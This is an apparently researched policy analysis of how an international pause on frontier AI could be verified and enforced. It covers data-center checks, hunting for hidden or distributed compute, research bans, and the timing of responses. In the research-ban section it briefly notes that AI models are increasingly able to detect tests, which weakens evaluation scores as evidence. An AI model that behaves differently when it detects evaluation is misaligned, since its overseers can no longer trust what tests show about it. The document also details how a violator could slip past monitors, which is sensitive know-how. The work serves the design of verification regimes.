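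Better security at the leading laboratories would lengthen the catch-up time. If it halved the diffusion rate and the follower did no extra research to compensate, the catch-up time would rise from 12 months to 14.9 months. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter instead, which is how Gan represents some hardware restrictions, would raise it to 13.5 months.

Gan's follower is a whole national program that keeps advancing in secret, with far more computing power than a hidden site would have. In the model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a project with a hundredth of the country's research compute would do its own research a tenth as fast. With the values above, the simple formula then gives a catch-up time of about 28 months, only a little more than double the original 12. The increase is this small because the formula lets the leader's ideas reach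 the follower at full speed, however few chips the follower has. A real project would need chips to reproduce those ideas, so 28 months is probably too short on these inputs. The result still suggests that taking away a violator's chips achieves less if the violator can copy from a stronger laboratory.

### From the leader's level to the danger level

After catching up with the leader, a follower must still reach the danger level, and it has nobody left to copy from. In the simple example, the follower passes the leader at 3.4 points a month. At that pace, it would need about 29 more months if the danger level were another 100 points ahead, a distance the leader used to cover in six months. The whole breakout would take about 41 months. Acceleration would shorten this, possibly by a lot.

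Gan's full simulation shows the same slowdown. A follower that starts cheating on the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the frozen leader after a year. The leader waits out the full pause but is still first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. At equal capability, the follower's own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's speed. Gan therefore treats the catch-up date as decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance if a country could use it against its rival. A rival with as much compute as the leader would not slow down this way after catching up.

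How much further a follower must go after catching up depends on how capable AI is when the pause begins. Gan's pause begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering, which is already close to fully automated AI research, the danger level in the running example. A follower that caught up to that point would have little further to go, so the 12 months would be most of its breakout time.

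## Checking what declared data centers are doing

The 12-month breakout example allowed five months for inspectors to establish a violation. The actual time depends partly on where the violation happens. Declared data centers are the easiest places to monitor because inspectors know where they are and can install equipment there. They are also tempting places to cheat because they would hold far more chips than the million or so that might escape tracing.

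### What an operator has to show

An operator has to show that all its declared chips are in place, that it can account for their time, and that no run, or chain of runs that build on one another, exceeds the limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates two tasks at a declared site: checking that the work is what the operator declared, and checking that the chips did no other work.

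*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how an operator could account for its chips' time. The operator would keep a record of what the chips did, let a verifier test the record, and show that the chip-hours not accounted for are too few for a violation.

The share of chip-hours an operator must account for depends on what the verifier wants to rule out. At 40 percent utilization, a run at the limit of 10^24 FLOP takes about 690,000 H100-equivalent hours. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents supplies 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, so its operator would have to account for more than 99.6 percent of them to rule out one such run. Reaching the danger level in the running example, 10^26 FLOP, takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 32 percent of the total. If the register left 10 percent of chip-hours unaccounted for, the verifier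 would miss many breaches of the limit, but a run to the danger level would take 289 days using only those hours.

| Check | What it observes | How soon it could reveal a breach | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts, seals and cameras | Whether declared chips are in place | Same day on camera, otherwise at the next visit | Usable now |
| Advance declarations | Planned runs | Before the run, if the operator is honest | Usable now |
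| Replay of records | Whether the recorded work really ran | After each round of random checks | Research and small pilots |
| Limits on connections | Cabling and data rates | They slow a run down; inspections reveal tampering | Minor changes to existing technology |
| On-chip meters | Operations performed | During the run | Years away |
| Network taps | Data entering and leaving | After each round of random checks | Design and early pilot |
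| Power measurements | The rhythm of training | Minutes to a day | Tested in simulation |

### Counting chips and declaring runs

Inspectors could begin counting chips immediately. Scher and Thiergart propose that they visit data centers to do this and install cameras to make sure that no chips leave. Inspectors can check a random sample. If an operator has swapped 1 percent of its chips for dummies, checking 300 gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one dummy. Seals help between visits, but in the MIRI working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya doubts that they can fully protect hardware from a capable government in the near future. Cankaya's design therefore also relies on cameras, sensors or guards.

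An honest declaration shows what a data center's chips are being used for, which a chip count can't, and it gives earlier notice than any other check. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article for War on the Rocks, considers an agreement in which the United States and China would have to declare any training run above a set size in advance and let others monitor it. This is weaker than a cap because both countries could keep training larger models. Daley thinks such an agreement is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. Even a false declaration is useful to inspectors, because it commits the operator to a specific account that other checks can contradict.

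### Replaying the records of a run

*OVIG* (2026) describes a method called proof-of-learning, in which the operator saves the model's state at intervals and records which data it used in between. A verifier can then start from one saved state, repeat the training updates and check whether they lead to the next saved state.

To guard against later editing, the operator hands over a hash of each record when creating it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies this to fine-tuning and has the client recompute selected steps inside a sealed-off part of a processor.

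Random sampling reduces the number of records that need checking. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that if 0.1 percent of records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one, however many records there are. At the 100,000-chip site, a secret run of 10^24 FLOP would take up about 0.32 percent of the site's work over 90 days. If the operator disguised the run with false records, and each record covered the same amount of chip time, about 930 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of exposing it.

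AI chips round their results, and the order in which they do the arithmetic can change the last digits, so an honest replay may not match the original run exactly. If the verifier tolerates small differences, a cheater could hide some changes within them. *OVIG* finds exact replay difficult to deploy in training software built for speed and tries to measure how much results differ between honest runs. For inference, which means running a finished model, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) concludes that modern inference software gives identical results if the verifier knows the key conditions of the original run. Replay is therefore closer to ready for sites that only serve users than for sites that train models.

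Daley points out that if a verifier detects a forbidden run only after the operator has trained and copied the model, the finding is still informative but comes too late to be a warning. The main run in the example takes 29 days on 100,000 H100-equivalents. If weekly checks caught it in the first round, about three weeks of the run would remain, whereas quarterly checks could easily miss it until it had finished.

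### Limits on connections and monitors on the hardware

Chips in a large training run have to exchange updates constantly, whereas a model that answers users sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. If a group could send only 10 megabytes a second, sending one full update for a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would take 28 hours. Inspectors would need access to the hardware but not to the operator's code. The main threat to this method is research on training with less communication. Google DeepMind has reduced communication between sites a hundredfold, and if the same saving were possible here, the update would take 17 minutes.

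A meter on the chip could report a breach during a training run. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations. But Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop a secure meter and another four years to get it into wide use. Even the shorter total, five and a half years, is more than twice the 31-month drift time in the running example. A way to prove which model produced an answer may be available sooner. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that providers could adapt existing secure hardware for this within two to three years if a regulator required it, but finds that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents such a service.

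Network taps can be added to existing sites. Cankaya and colleagues designed a device that sits on every cable between a data center and the outside world and hashes all traffic. The verifier receives only the hashes and can later demand a replay of any record. Optical splitters let the operator see exactly what the verifier receives, so neither side has to trust a chip the other built.

The taps detect attempts to move the results of secret work out of the building, but they don't directly reveal the work itself. Some results could also get past the taps, hidden in slight variations in a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that these variations could carry 40 megabits a second out of a fully used site with 200,000 chips, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact replay would prevent most of this leakage.

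Nobody has yet tested the full device, though a demonstration version should cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two related trials. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with replay on one rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures.

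### Detecting training from its power use

Inspectors can use an electricity meter without trusting anything inside the operator's machines. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used one to look for a pattern typical of training. In most large runs, the chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls at that pace. A model serving many users doesn't produce this regular pattern. The pace of training drifts when chips overheat or slow down, so Kimpson and colleagues used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that can track a signal as its frequency changes.

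The study simulated a site with many chips because it had no measurements from a real one. The simulated site ran either a large training run or inference, with smaller training jobs in the background in both cases. When the operator made no attempt to hide, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98 percent of runs when the frequency stayed steady but only 23 percent when it drifted moderately. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, which is a modest requirement.

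Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of disguising the training schedule, at 46 settings. The method still caught at least 95 percent of runs at 43 of those settings. A stronger version of one disguise hid training in 73 percent of five-minute periods. But by combining periods, the method caught 44 percent of these runs within an hour, 75 percent within six hours and 87 percent within a day, at a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent per run. Watching for longer would have caught very few of the remaining 13 percent, because their signal was too close to that of an innocent site.

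The disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same result, by 93 percent in a small experiment. On the chips in the running example, that would lengthen the main run from 29 days to 56. The violator would have a one-in-seven chance of evading the meter, but every other check would have 27 more days to detect the run. But a run at the 10^24 limit would take only 7 hours on those chips, or 13 with the disguise, so it could finish before the meter had gathered enough evidence.

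The 93 percent figure comes from a model with only 30 million parameters, and better tuning cut it to 81 percent, so it may not hold for large models. The simulation also left out equipment that could completely smooth the site's power use, although a second meter closer to the chips might counter that. A more basic problem for a compute limit is that the meter can't distinguish permitted training runs from forbidden ones, so it is most useful at sites that have declared no large training runs.

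Ansari wrote in April that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use, so even simulated rates are useful. If inspectors monitored 1,000 sites and ran a new test at each one every day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would produce about one false alarm a day. With false alarms that frequent, an alarm would be a good reason to visit a site but weak evidence for accusing its operator of a violation.

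Estimating the amount of computation from total energy use works much less well. In a companion study, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), the same team measured Nvidia A100 chips and found that energy per operation varies so much that many different workloads can use the same total energy. They hid work equal to 41 percent of a chip's peak capacity and calculated that the worst case was 116 percent. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster number format. The worst case fell to 5.9 percent if the verifier could also re-run the declared work, observe the chip's clock speed and make favorable assumptions about the hidden work. No method for observing the clock speed is ready to deploy. If 5.9 percent held across a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, an operator could still complete a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP in two days,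 but one of 10^26 FLOP would take more than six months.

### Adding up the compute behind one model

Even with a perfect record of every run, inspectors would have to decide which runs to add together. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^23 FLOP and then trains it further in two more runs of the same size, each run is below a limit of 10^24 FLOP, but the final model has used 2.4 × 10^24. Ansari lists fine-tuning, distillation, and spreading a run across several providers among the ways around today's thresholds. Daley treats a run split between companies or countries as an accounting problem, since inspectors may see every part without knowing that the parts belong together.

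Ordinary use can also contribute to training. During reinforcement learning, writing practice answers takes the same kind of computation as serving customers. If the answers took 9 × 10^23 FLOP and adjusting the model took 2 × 10^23, counting only the adjustments would capture less than a fifth of the total and miss the breach of the compute limit. A developer could also save answers from its normal service and decide months later to train on them. Cankaya expects that totals, such as a model's training FLOP or a site's split between training and inference, won't be enough to expose covert development, and wants evidence that identifies each piece of work.

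A rule that follows the model from one run to the next would close these gaps:

Counted compute = total carried over from the starting model + all operations in the new training, including writing and scoring practice answers + totals of any other models whose answers it learned from

Under this rule, the second run in the first example would already be illegal because it would bring the model's total compute to 1.6 × 10^24. Aguirre's proposal to count a teacher model's compute covers the last term. If an earlier model appears twice in a model's history, the earlier model's compute should count only once.

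Sites would need a register of chip-hours used, separate from the register of each model's training compute. When ten products build on one base model, that model's compute counts toward the total for each of the ten, but the site used those chip-hours only once. Inspectors would use the site register to look for unaccounted chip-hours and the model register to apply the compute limit. Every run should appear in both.

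The rule would be so strict that existing models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP would have no allowance left. They would need a separate one, like MIRI's 10^23 FLOP for post-training. That allowance would have to cover the model's whole life, since ten rounds of 10^23 FLOP add up to 10^24. The parties would also need to exempt AI-written text that a developer collects from the web by accident.

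To enforce the rule, verifiers need to know which model a run started from. Developers could register a hash of every saved version of a model, and verifiers could replay the first steps of a run to check that it started from the version the developer claims. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might design code or data to fool a partial replay, and they list detecting this as an unsolved problem.

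### What the checks give away

Checks that reassure a rival can also help it spy. Daley lists what a monitor might learn from a data center, including how fast a country can mobilize its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. A rival can also store power readings and chip counts that may have looked harmless when the government agreed to share them, and analyze them years later with better AI.

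Disagreement over inspections helped to defeat a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1963. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year, while the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty they signed left out underground tests. Daley expects AI monitoring to produce a similar dispute. A government that fears spying would restrict access, leaving doubt about whether it was complying. Opponents of the agreement would use that doubt to demand more access, which would increase the fear of spying.

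In MIRI's draft treaty, Scher and colleagues mostly choose transparency. They would require the treaty's agency to protect commercial secrets, but also to give the United States and China all of its monitoring data unfiltered, so that each could reach its own conclusions. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* favors openness about research itself. Companies would then have fewer secrets to protect, but hidden projects could copy the published research.

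Cankaya's design is meant to let a verifier check a data center's records without seeing confidential information. The records never leave the site. The verifier holds only their hashes and picks records at random, which the operator feeds into an isolated machine that gives an answer in a format both sides have agreed on. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) addresses the same problem in nuclear disarmament. It proposes an instrument that gives inspectors only the neutron counts they need to accept or reject a warhead, not a full spectrum that might reveal its design.

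If Cankaya's design works, Daley's argument has less force for this kind of check. A verifier could increase its random checks from 3,200 to 32,000 and be far more likely to catch a cheat, without seeing more of the underlying records. Greater assurance would then require more of the operator's computing time but reveal few additional secrets. Daley asks for this kind of separation between assurance and disclosure, calling it "filterability", but regards it as unproven against a hostile state.

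The argument is stronger for power measurements. To learn more from an energy meter, the verifier needs to know the chips' clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might detect it. They also cite research in which observers used a chip's magnetic signals to work out the design of the model running on it. An antenna that makes the check more accurate could therefore also expose the operator's secrets. A sealed device that processes the signal and reports only the clock speed might help, but both sides would have to trust it.

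Even the hash-based design requires more disclosure when a match fails, because the cause could be cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree beforehand on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, to follow until they know the cause. Governments could demand the next step after every minor fault in order to spy, or blame every mismatch on a fault to hide cheating. The parties would need to test the system together first, to learn how often matches fail at honest sites and how many failures should trigger each step.

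## Finding undeclared computing and forbidden research

Inspectors can replay records and read meters only at data centers they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of enforcement to fail as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. Inspectors who track new chips or monitor declared ones start from hardware they know exists, but searchers must find an unknown site among millions of ordinary buildings. If the search fails, governments will monitor only the computing that their rivals chose to declare.

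### Signs before a site runs

In the 12-month breakout example, governments need four months to respond, so they must establish the violation by the end of month 8. The violator has its chips by month 2.5 and a running site by month 5.5. Therefore, methods that detect the site's heat or electricity use have only two and a half months to work, whereas a method that detects missing chips could have all eight.

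| Method | Earliest useful month in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing chips from the factory | 0 | Misses chips hidden before the count |
| Informants and intelligence | 0 | A small, loyal staff |
| Permits, equipment sales, images of construction | 2.5 | Existing or underground buildings |
| Heat images and electricity records | 5.5 | Small sites, private generators |
| Inspection on suspicion | After another method gives a lead | Needs an address |

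Scher and Thiergart recommend tracing AI chips instead of hunting for data centers. Tracing can start at the factory, and they count fewer than 20 fabrication plants that matter for AI chips. In 2024, more than 80 percent of the electricity that data centers used went to work other than AI, so a search for data centers would mostly turn up the wrong ones. However, sales records usually identify the chips' owner but not the building they are in. *Introducing Plan A* describes a way around this, in which both countries move their chips to licensed data centers that the other side's auditors can visit. Any large group of chips found elsewhere would then be evidence of a violation.

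Construction also leaves traces, including building permits, equipment sales and changes visible from space. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one independent check among several, because permits and company publications alone are not enough. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that many sites below 100 megawatts go unreported and could add up to significant computing power. The violator's 100-megawatt site in the running example would be near the top of that range.

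*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines the extreme case of a seabed site with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Its builders would need pressure vessels from a shipyard, and only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines. They would also need one of perhaps 20 to 30 ships able to lay a large power cable. Satellites can monitor the shipyards and locate the ships, even when their transponders are off.

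Once the site was running, it would be much harder to find. Even at 200 megawatts, a current of 0.17 meters a second would disperse the heat enough to hide it from satellites. The transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, but a listening buoy would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometers to detect the hum, which usually means inside the country's territorial waters. Ships and wind farms produce the same tone.

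Repairs might still reveal an underwater site. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a site with 100,000 chips would have one every half hour. Not every interruption needs a technician, but an underwater site would need either frequent visits by ship or a lot of spare equipment. Teague and colleagues conclude that a violator would do better to build underground or inside an ordinary industrial building, where deliveries and staff attract no attention. Such a site may be easier to detect once it is running, but by then most of the warning time will have passed.

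Informants can reveal a project at any stage. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests copying this program for AI and offering asylum to informants and their families. IFP, a Washington think tank, expects intelligence agencies to do much of the checking if governments reach a deal before the technical methods are ready. It wants the agencies to prepare now by combining intercepted communications, informants, satellite and infrared images, and records of the chip supply chain.

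Turning a tip or a suspicious image into a finding that other governments will accept usually requires an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand one at short notice, anywhere in another member's territory, and the inspected member has no right to refuse. An AI agreement that copied this rule would rely on a procedure that no member of the convention has ever used.

### How size and concealment change the search

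Koopmanschap and Barten rate three ways of finding a site from outside, for sites of four sizes. In each cell below, the first rating is for a site that nobody is trying to hide, and the second is for one that is deliberately concealed.

| Method | Cooperation needed | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | None | Works / partly | Works / fails | Fails / fails | Fails / fails |
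| Aircraft | Access to airspace | Works / partly | Works / fails | Partly / fails | Fails / fails |
| Electricity records | Help from utilities | Works / partly | Partly / fails | Partly / fails | Fails / fails |

The ratings depend mainly on cooling and power. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents typically has an array of cooling towers or large chillers to shed its 10 megawatts of heat. That is unusual for such a small building, since only 3 percent of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

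The evidence for the 10,000 mark is thin. It comes from one program that classified buildings from satellite images. The program found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than open researchers can.

A steady load of 10 megawatts is noticeable in electricity records but not unusual. Smelters, chip factories and large hospitals also run day and night, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which draw up to 500 megawatts. A violator that generates its own power would not appear in these records.

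The host country's cooperation improves the search only for unconcealed sites. For those, electricity records and aircraft partly work at 1,000 H100-equivalents, where satellites fail. For concealed sites, all three methods get the same ratings at every size. Access to utility records and airspace would therefore help a willing government find a company cheating on its territory, but would do little against a government that is itself cheating.

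A violator that keeps its site small needs more time. With 10,000 H100-equivalents instead of 100,000, the main run in the example takes 289 days instead of 29. Gathering the chips takes about two months less, but the breakout still takes roughly six months longer, even if research and trial runs take no longer on the smaller site. A government that can reliably find the larger sites therefore gains warning time even if it never finds the smaller ones.

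### Turning methods into a delay

Ratings such as "partly works" don't say how long detection takes. A simple way to estimate it is to assume that findings arrive at a steady average rate of m a month. The chance of at least one finding within t months is then:

Chance of detection = 1 − e^(−mt)

At m = 0.1, the chance of detection is 45 percent within six months and 70 percent within twelve. The running example allows five months for detection, which would be optimistic at this rate, since governments would have found only 39 percent of violations by then. They have a 55 percent chance of finding the violation by month 8, in time to respond. Methods that need an operating site can be used only in the last two and a half of those eight months, so their chance at the same rate is 22 percent. For a 90 percent chance by month 8, m would have to be about 0.29.

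If m counts leads rather than confirmed findings, governments also have to subtract the time it takes to confirm a lead. Suppose an inspection takes a month to arrange and complete. The lead must then arrive by month 7, and the chance falls from 55 percent to 50 percent.

Nobody has measured m for hidden data centers. Epoch AI's assumption about how much chip smuggling to China was discovered offers a rough comparison. If investigators and journalists noticed a quarter of it within a year, m would be 0.024, and the chance of detection by month 8 would be 17 percent. Epoch AI's full range of 10 to 80 percent gives a chance of 7 to 66 percent by month 8. A treaty with inspectors and rewards for informants should do better than journalists and customs officers, but nobody knows how much better.

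Governments will overestimate their chance of finding hidden sites if they treat detection methods as independent when those methods tend to miss the same sites. Suppose satellites, aircraft and heat images would each find a hidden site half the time. If they were independent, all three would miss only one site in eight, so governments would find 87.5 percent of sites. But suppose 40 percent of hidden sites are deep underground, where all three methods fail, and each method independently finds five-sixths of the rest. Each method still finds half of all sites, but together they find only about 60 percent.

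A fourth method with the same blind spot would add almost nothing. An informant program that exposed half of all projects, whether underground or not, would raise the total to about 80 percent. Governments should therefore ask what each new method can find that the existing ones can't.

Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers of verification, three of which rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They acknowledge that whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices, and that interviews depend on whether those accomplices can lie convincingly. A project with a small, carefully chosen staff would weaken both and leave fewer people for intelligence agencies to recruit. A violator with an underground site and its own generator could defeat both satellites and electricity records, although Koopmanschap and Barten call them independent.

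### Training spread over many small sites

A violator may be able to spread its chips across several sites. In low-communication training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging compressed updates with the others, which may allow much slower connections between sites. Kryś, Sharma and Egan distinguish distributed training, which uses several clusters, from decentralized training, in which members of a community contribute hardware. A government that wanted secrecy would probably use clusters it controlled.

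Distributed training weakens any search for large buildings. Scher and Thiergart give the example of splitting 100,000 H100s among 20 sites of 5,000. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and would be too small for satellites to find reliably. The two think a state could easily afford this if it added around 30 percent to the cost. *Beyond Training* adds that the computing and data traffic at each site could look like work unrelated to AI. Ansari discusses a skeptic, Mueller, who considers AI just another form of distributed computing and thinks governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general. Ansari warns that if distributed training keeps improving, governments could within a decade lose the ability to detect large runs physically.

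MIRI's draft treaty forbids training a model across linked clusters that are each below its registration threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, but if inspectors found one cluster, a violator could deny that it was linked to others. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes to make such secret training harder by also requiring registration above 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Older chips can have as much memory as an H100 but compute more slowly. Under the original rule, an unregistered site could hold about 50 Nvidia A100s with 80 gigabytes each, but the memory rule would allow only 16. MIRI calculates that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites.

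MIRI expects three things to expose such a network. The count of chips at the start of the agreement would leave few for a violator to collect. Tens of thousands of sites would need visits from technicians, any of whom could report the project. Inspectors who examined one site might also find traces of its connections to others. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), the full study behind MIRI's proposal, adds that forensic accounting could reveal the purchases and rents for so many sites.

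The cost and size estimates come from a simulator that extrapolates published experiments to scales nobody has tried. Rahman provides optimistic, expected and conservative settings because it is uncertain how much quality a model loses when sites compress their updates. One large public experiment trained Covenant 72B over the internet (Import AI, *ImportAI 449*, 2026). About 20 participants, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained the 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens (fragments of text). That took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, by the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, which is almost half of MIRI's 10^24 ceiling. Going from 20 sites to tens of thousands is a very large extrapolation, and the true cost could be much higher or lower than the simulator's estimate.

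MIRI's argument that someone involved would reveal a secret run is convincing for the largest runs but not for smaller ones. At 40 percent utilization, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days, or at least 2,000 sites of 16 chips, and more once the violator allows for lost efficiency. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes only about 320 H100-equivalents, or 20 sites, which a few trusted technicians could maintain. In the running example, a run of that size is harmless at first, but 20 hidden sites will be enough to train a dangerous model once better methods lower the danger level to 10^24 FLOP.

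Splitting a project among several sites also gives searchers more chances to find part of it. Suppose one large site has a detection rate of 0.1 a month, and dividing it among 20 sites cuts the rate to 0.01 for each. The combined rate is then 0.2, and the chance of finding at least one site within eight months rises from 55 percent to 80 percent. This assumes that no single gap in the search hides many of the sites at once. It also counts any discovery as a success, although finding one small site may not prove that a larger project exists. Inspectors would still have to find the other sites or show that this one had exchanged training updates with them.

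### Checking a ban on research

Forbidden research is harder to find than forbidden training because it needs little equipment. About half of the improvements in Barnett's study needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents, and MIRI's registration threshold is 16. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Aaron Scher of MIRI writes that he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The paper lists 28 ways to check or support a ban, most of which focus on researchers, their employers and the large computers they would eventually need.

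Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of researchers matter for frontier AI, few enough to monitor for now. Inspectors could interview them, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows at chemical plants. An international judge could also authorize searches of their files, since research tends to leave records of ideas, code and experiments. Scher suggests permanent auditors at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, like the resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

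An AI system could also review all of a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect the company's other secrets. Inspectors would have to check that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the AI system. A cheaper rule would require several employees from different divisions to regularly sign statements that no forbidden research was under way, but Scher expects this to fail against a competent adversary.

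The most useful check on forbidden research may come when somebody tries to apply a discovery. A group with a few hidden chips can test an idea, but many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, and training a strong model takes far more hardware. Most of that hardware would be in monitored data centers, where inspectors could review the code for every large run and look for undeclared methods. Two countries could run these inspections without knowing where a discovery came from, but they would miss a violator that used the method only on its own hidden chips.

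Inspectors could also look for unexplained improvement in permitted models. If an agreement limits both compute and research, models shouldn't get much better, so a sudden gain would suggest that someone had found a new method. But models are getting better at detecting tests, and nobody can reliably predict how much a change in training will improve a model. An unexpected score would therefore justify an investigation but wouldn't prove a violation.

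A ban could slow research even if inspectors missed many violations. Scher guesses that making frontier research a crime would cut the effort spent on it to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, because most people obey the law and investors avoid illegal projects. If progress slowed in proportion, 10 percent of the effort would stretch the drift time in the running example from 2.6 years to 26. The 26-year figure is probably far too optimistic, because the people who carried on might be unusually capable and AI could replace many of those who stopped.

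Automating AI research would also weaken the checks. Today a covert research project needs both experts and chips, but once AI can do the research, it will mostly need chips. Fewer employees would then know about the project, so fewer could report it. AI systems are also much easier to copy and hide than human researchers. Governments could scan the work of AI models on monitored chips for forbidden research, and Scher notes that this raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people. But the scans would miss models running on hidden chips, which Scher considers the hardest problem for a research ban.

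Suppose inspectors miss a discovery that cuts the compute needed for the danger level tenfold, from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. If the method spreads, the drift time for permitted models falls from 31 months to about 15. Every potential violator also needs only 10,000 H100-equivalents for the 29-day run instead of 100,000. At the 2025 smuggling rate, a violator could gather them in about a week instead of two and a half months, reducing the breakout time to just under 10 months. Governments would have less than six months to establish the violation, and at m = 0.1 their chance of doing so in time would fall from 55 percent to 44. The value of m would probably fall too, since satellites can partly detect a concealed site with 100,000 H100-equivalents but not one with 10,000.

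If the discoverer keeps the method secret, only its own breakout time shortens at first. Other governments would keep planning for a drift time of 31 months and a breakout time of 12 months, unaware that a leak could shorten both or that one violator could already break out sooner than they estimate.

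## Responding in time and deterring violations

Governments still have to act on a finding before the breakout time runs out. In the running example, inspectors establish the violation in month 5, governments need four months to stop the project, and the violator would reach the danger level in month 12. A party that expects the others to act in time may decide not to cheat.

### From an alarm to an effect

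An alarm might be a failed replay, an unexplained heat source or an informant's tip. Inspectors first have to confirm that it is real and then attribute it, which means showing who ordered the work. Attribution matters because a government can close a company's hidden site within days if it knew nothing about it, but will protect a site it runs itself. Confirmation and attribution count toward the detection delay, and the remaining steps count toward the response delay.

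The table below shows one way to divide the nine months. All the times are assumptions, and the last column follows the stages of the 12-month breakout.

| Step | Time taken | Finished in month | What the violator is doing by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | – | 3.5 | Converting a site; it already has its chips |
| Confirm | 1 month | 4.5 | Converting the site |
| Attribute | 2 weeks | 5 | Converting the site |
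| Judge importance | 2 weeks | 5.5 | Starting research and trial runs |
| Choose a response | 6 weeks | 7 | Trial runs |
| Carry it out | 2 months | 9 | Ready to start the main run |

The margin is nominally three months, but a response that works by stopping the main run has only one month, because that run ends in month 10. After that, the violator has a model it can copy, and it could move the post-training to another site.

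Governments could save time by preparing a response before they decide to use it. If they began preparing when inspectors confirmed the alarm, and only two weeks of work remained after the decision, the response would take effect in month 7.5. That would add six weeks to the margin without any improvement in detection.

Gan cites a US government assessment from May 1989, made during negotiations over START, the treaty that cut Soviet and American long-range nuclear weapons. The assessment treated collecting information, evaluating the strategic significance of cheating, and having timely countermeasures as separate tasks. Most research on verifying AI agreements is about collecting information.

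### Deciding whether a violation matters

In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*, Scowcroft (1989) told President George H. W. Bush that the fundamental issue was whether START served American interests even though the United States could not detect all cheating. The American position at the time came close to demanding that all cheating be detectable. Scowcroft's staff warned that this standard would strain the intelligence agencies and expose American facilities to a potentially dangerous amount of Soviet inspection. They described an alternative standard, to detect cheating in time to react if it was large enough to change the military balance. They wrote that the hardest part would be deciding how much cheating would change the balance. If each side had 10,000 weapons, 500 hidden ones probably wouldn't matter, but if each side had 1,000,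 they might.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States has called a treaty "effectively verifiable" if it was confident it could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat.

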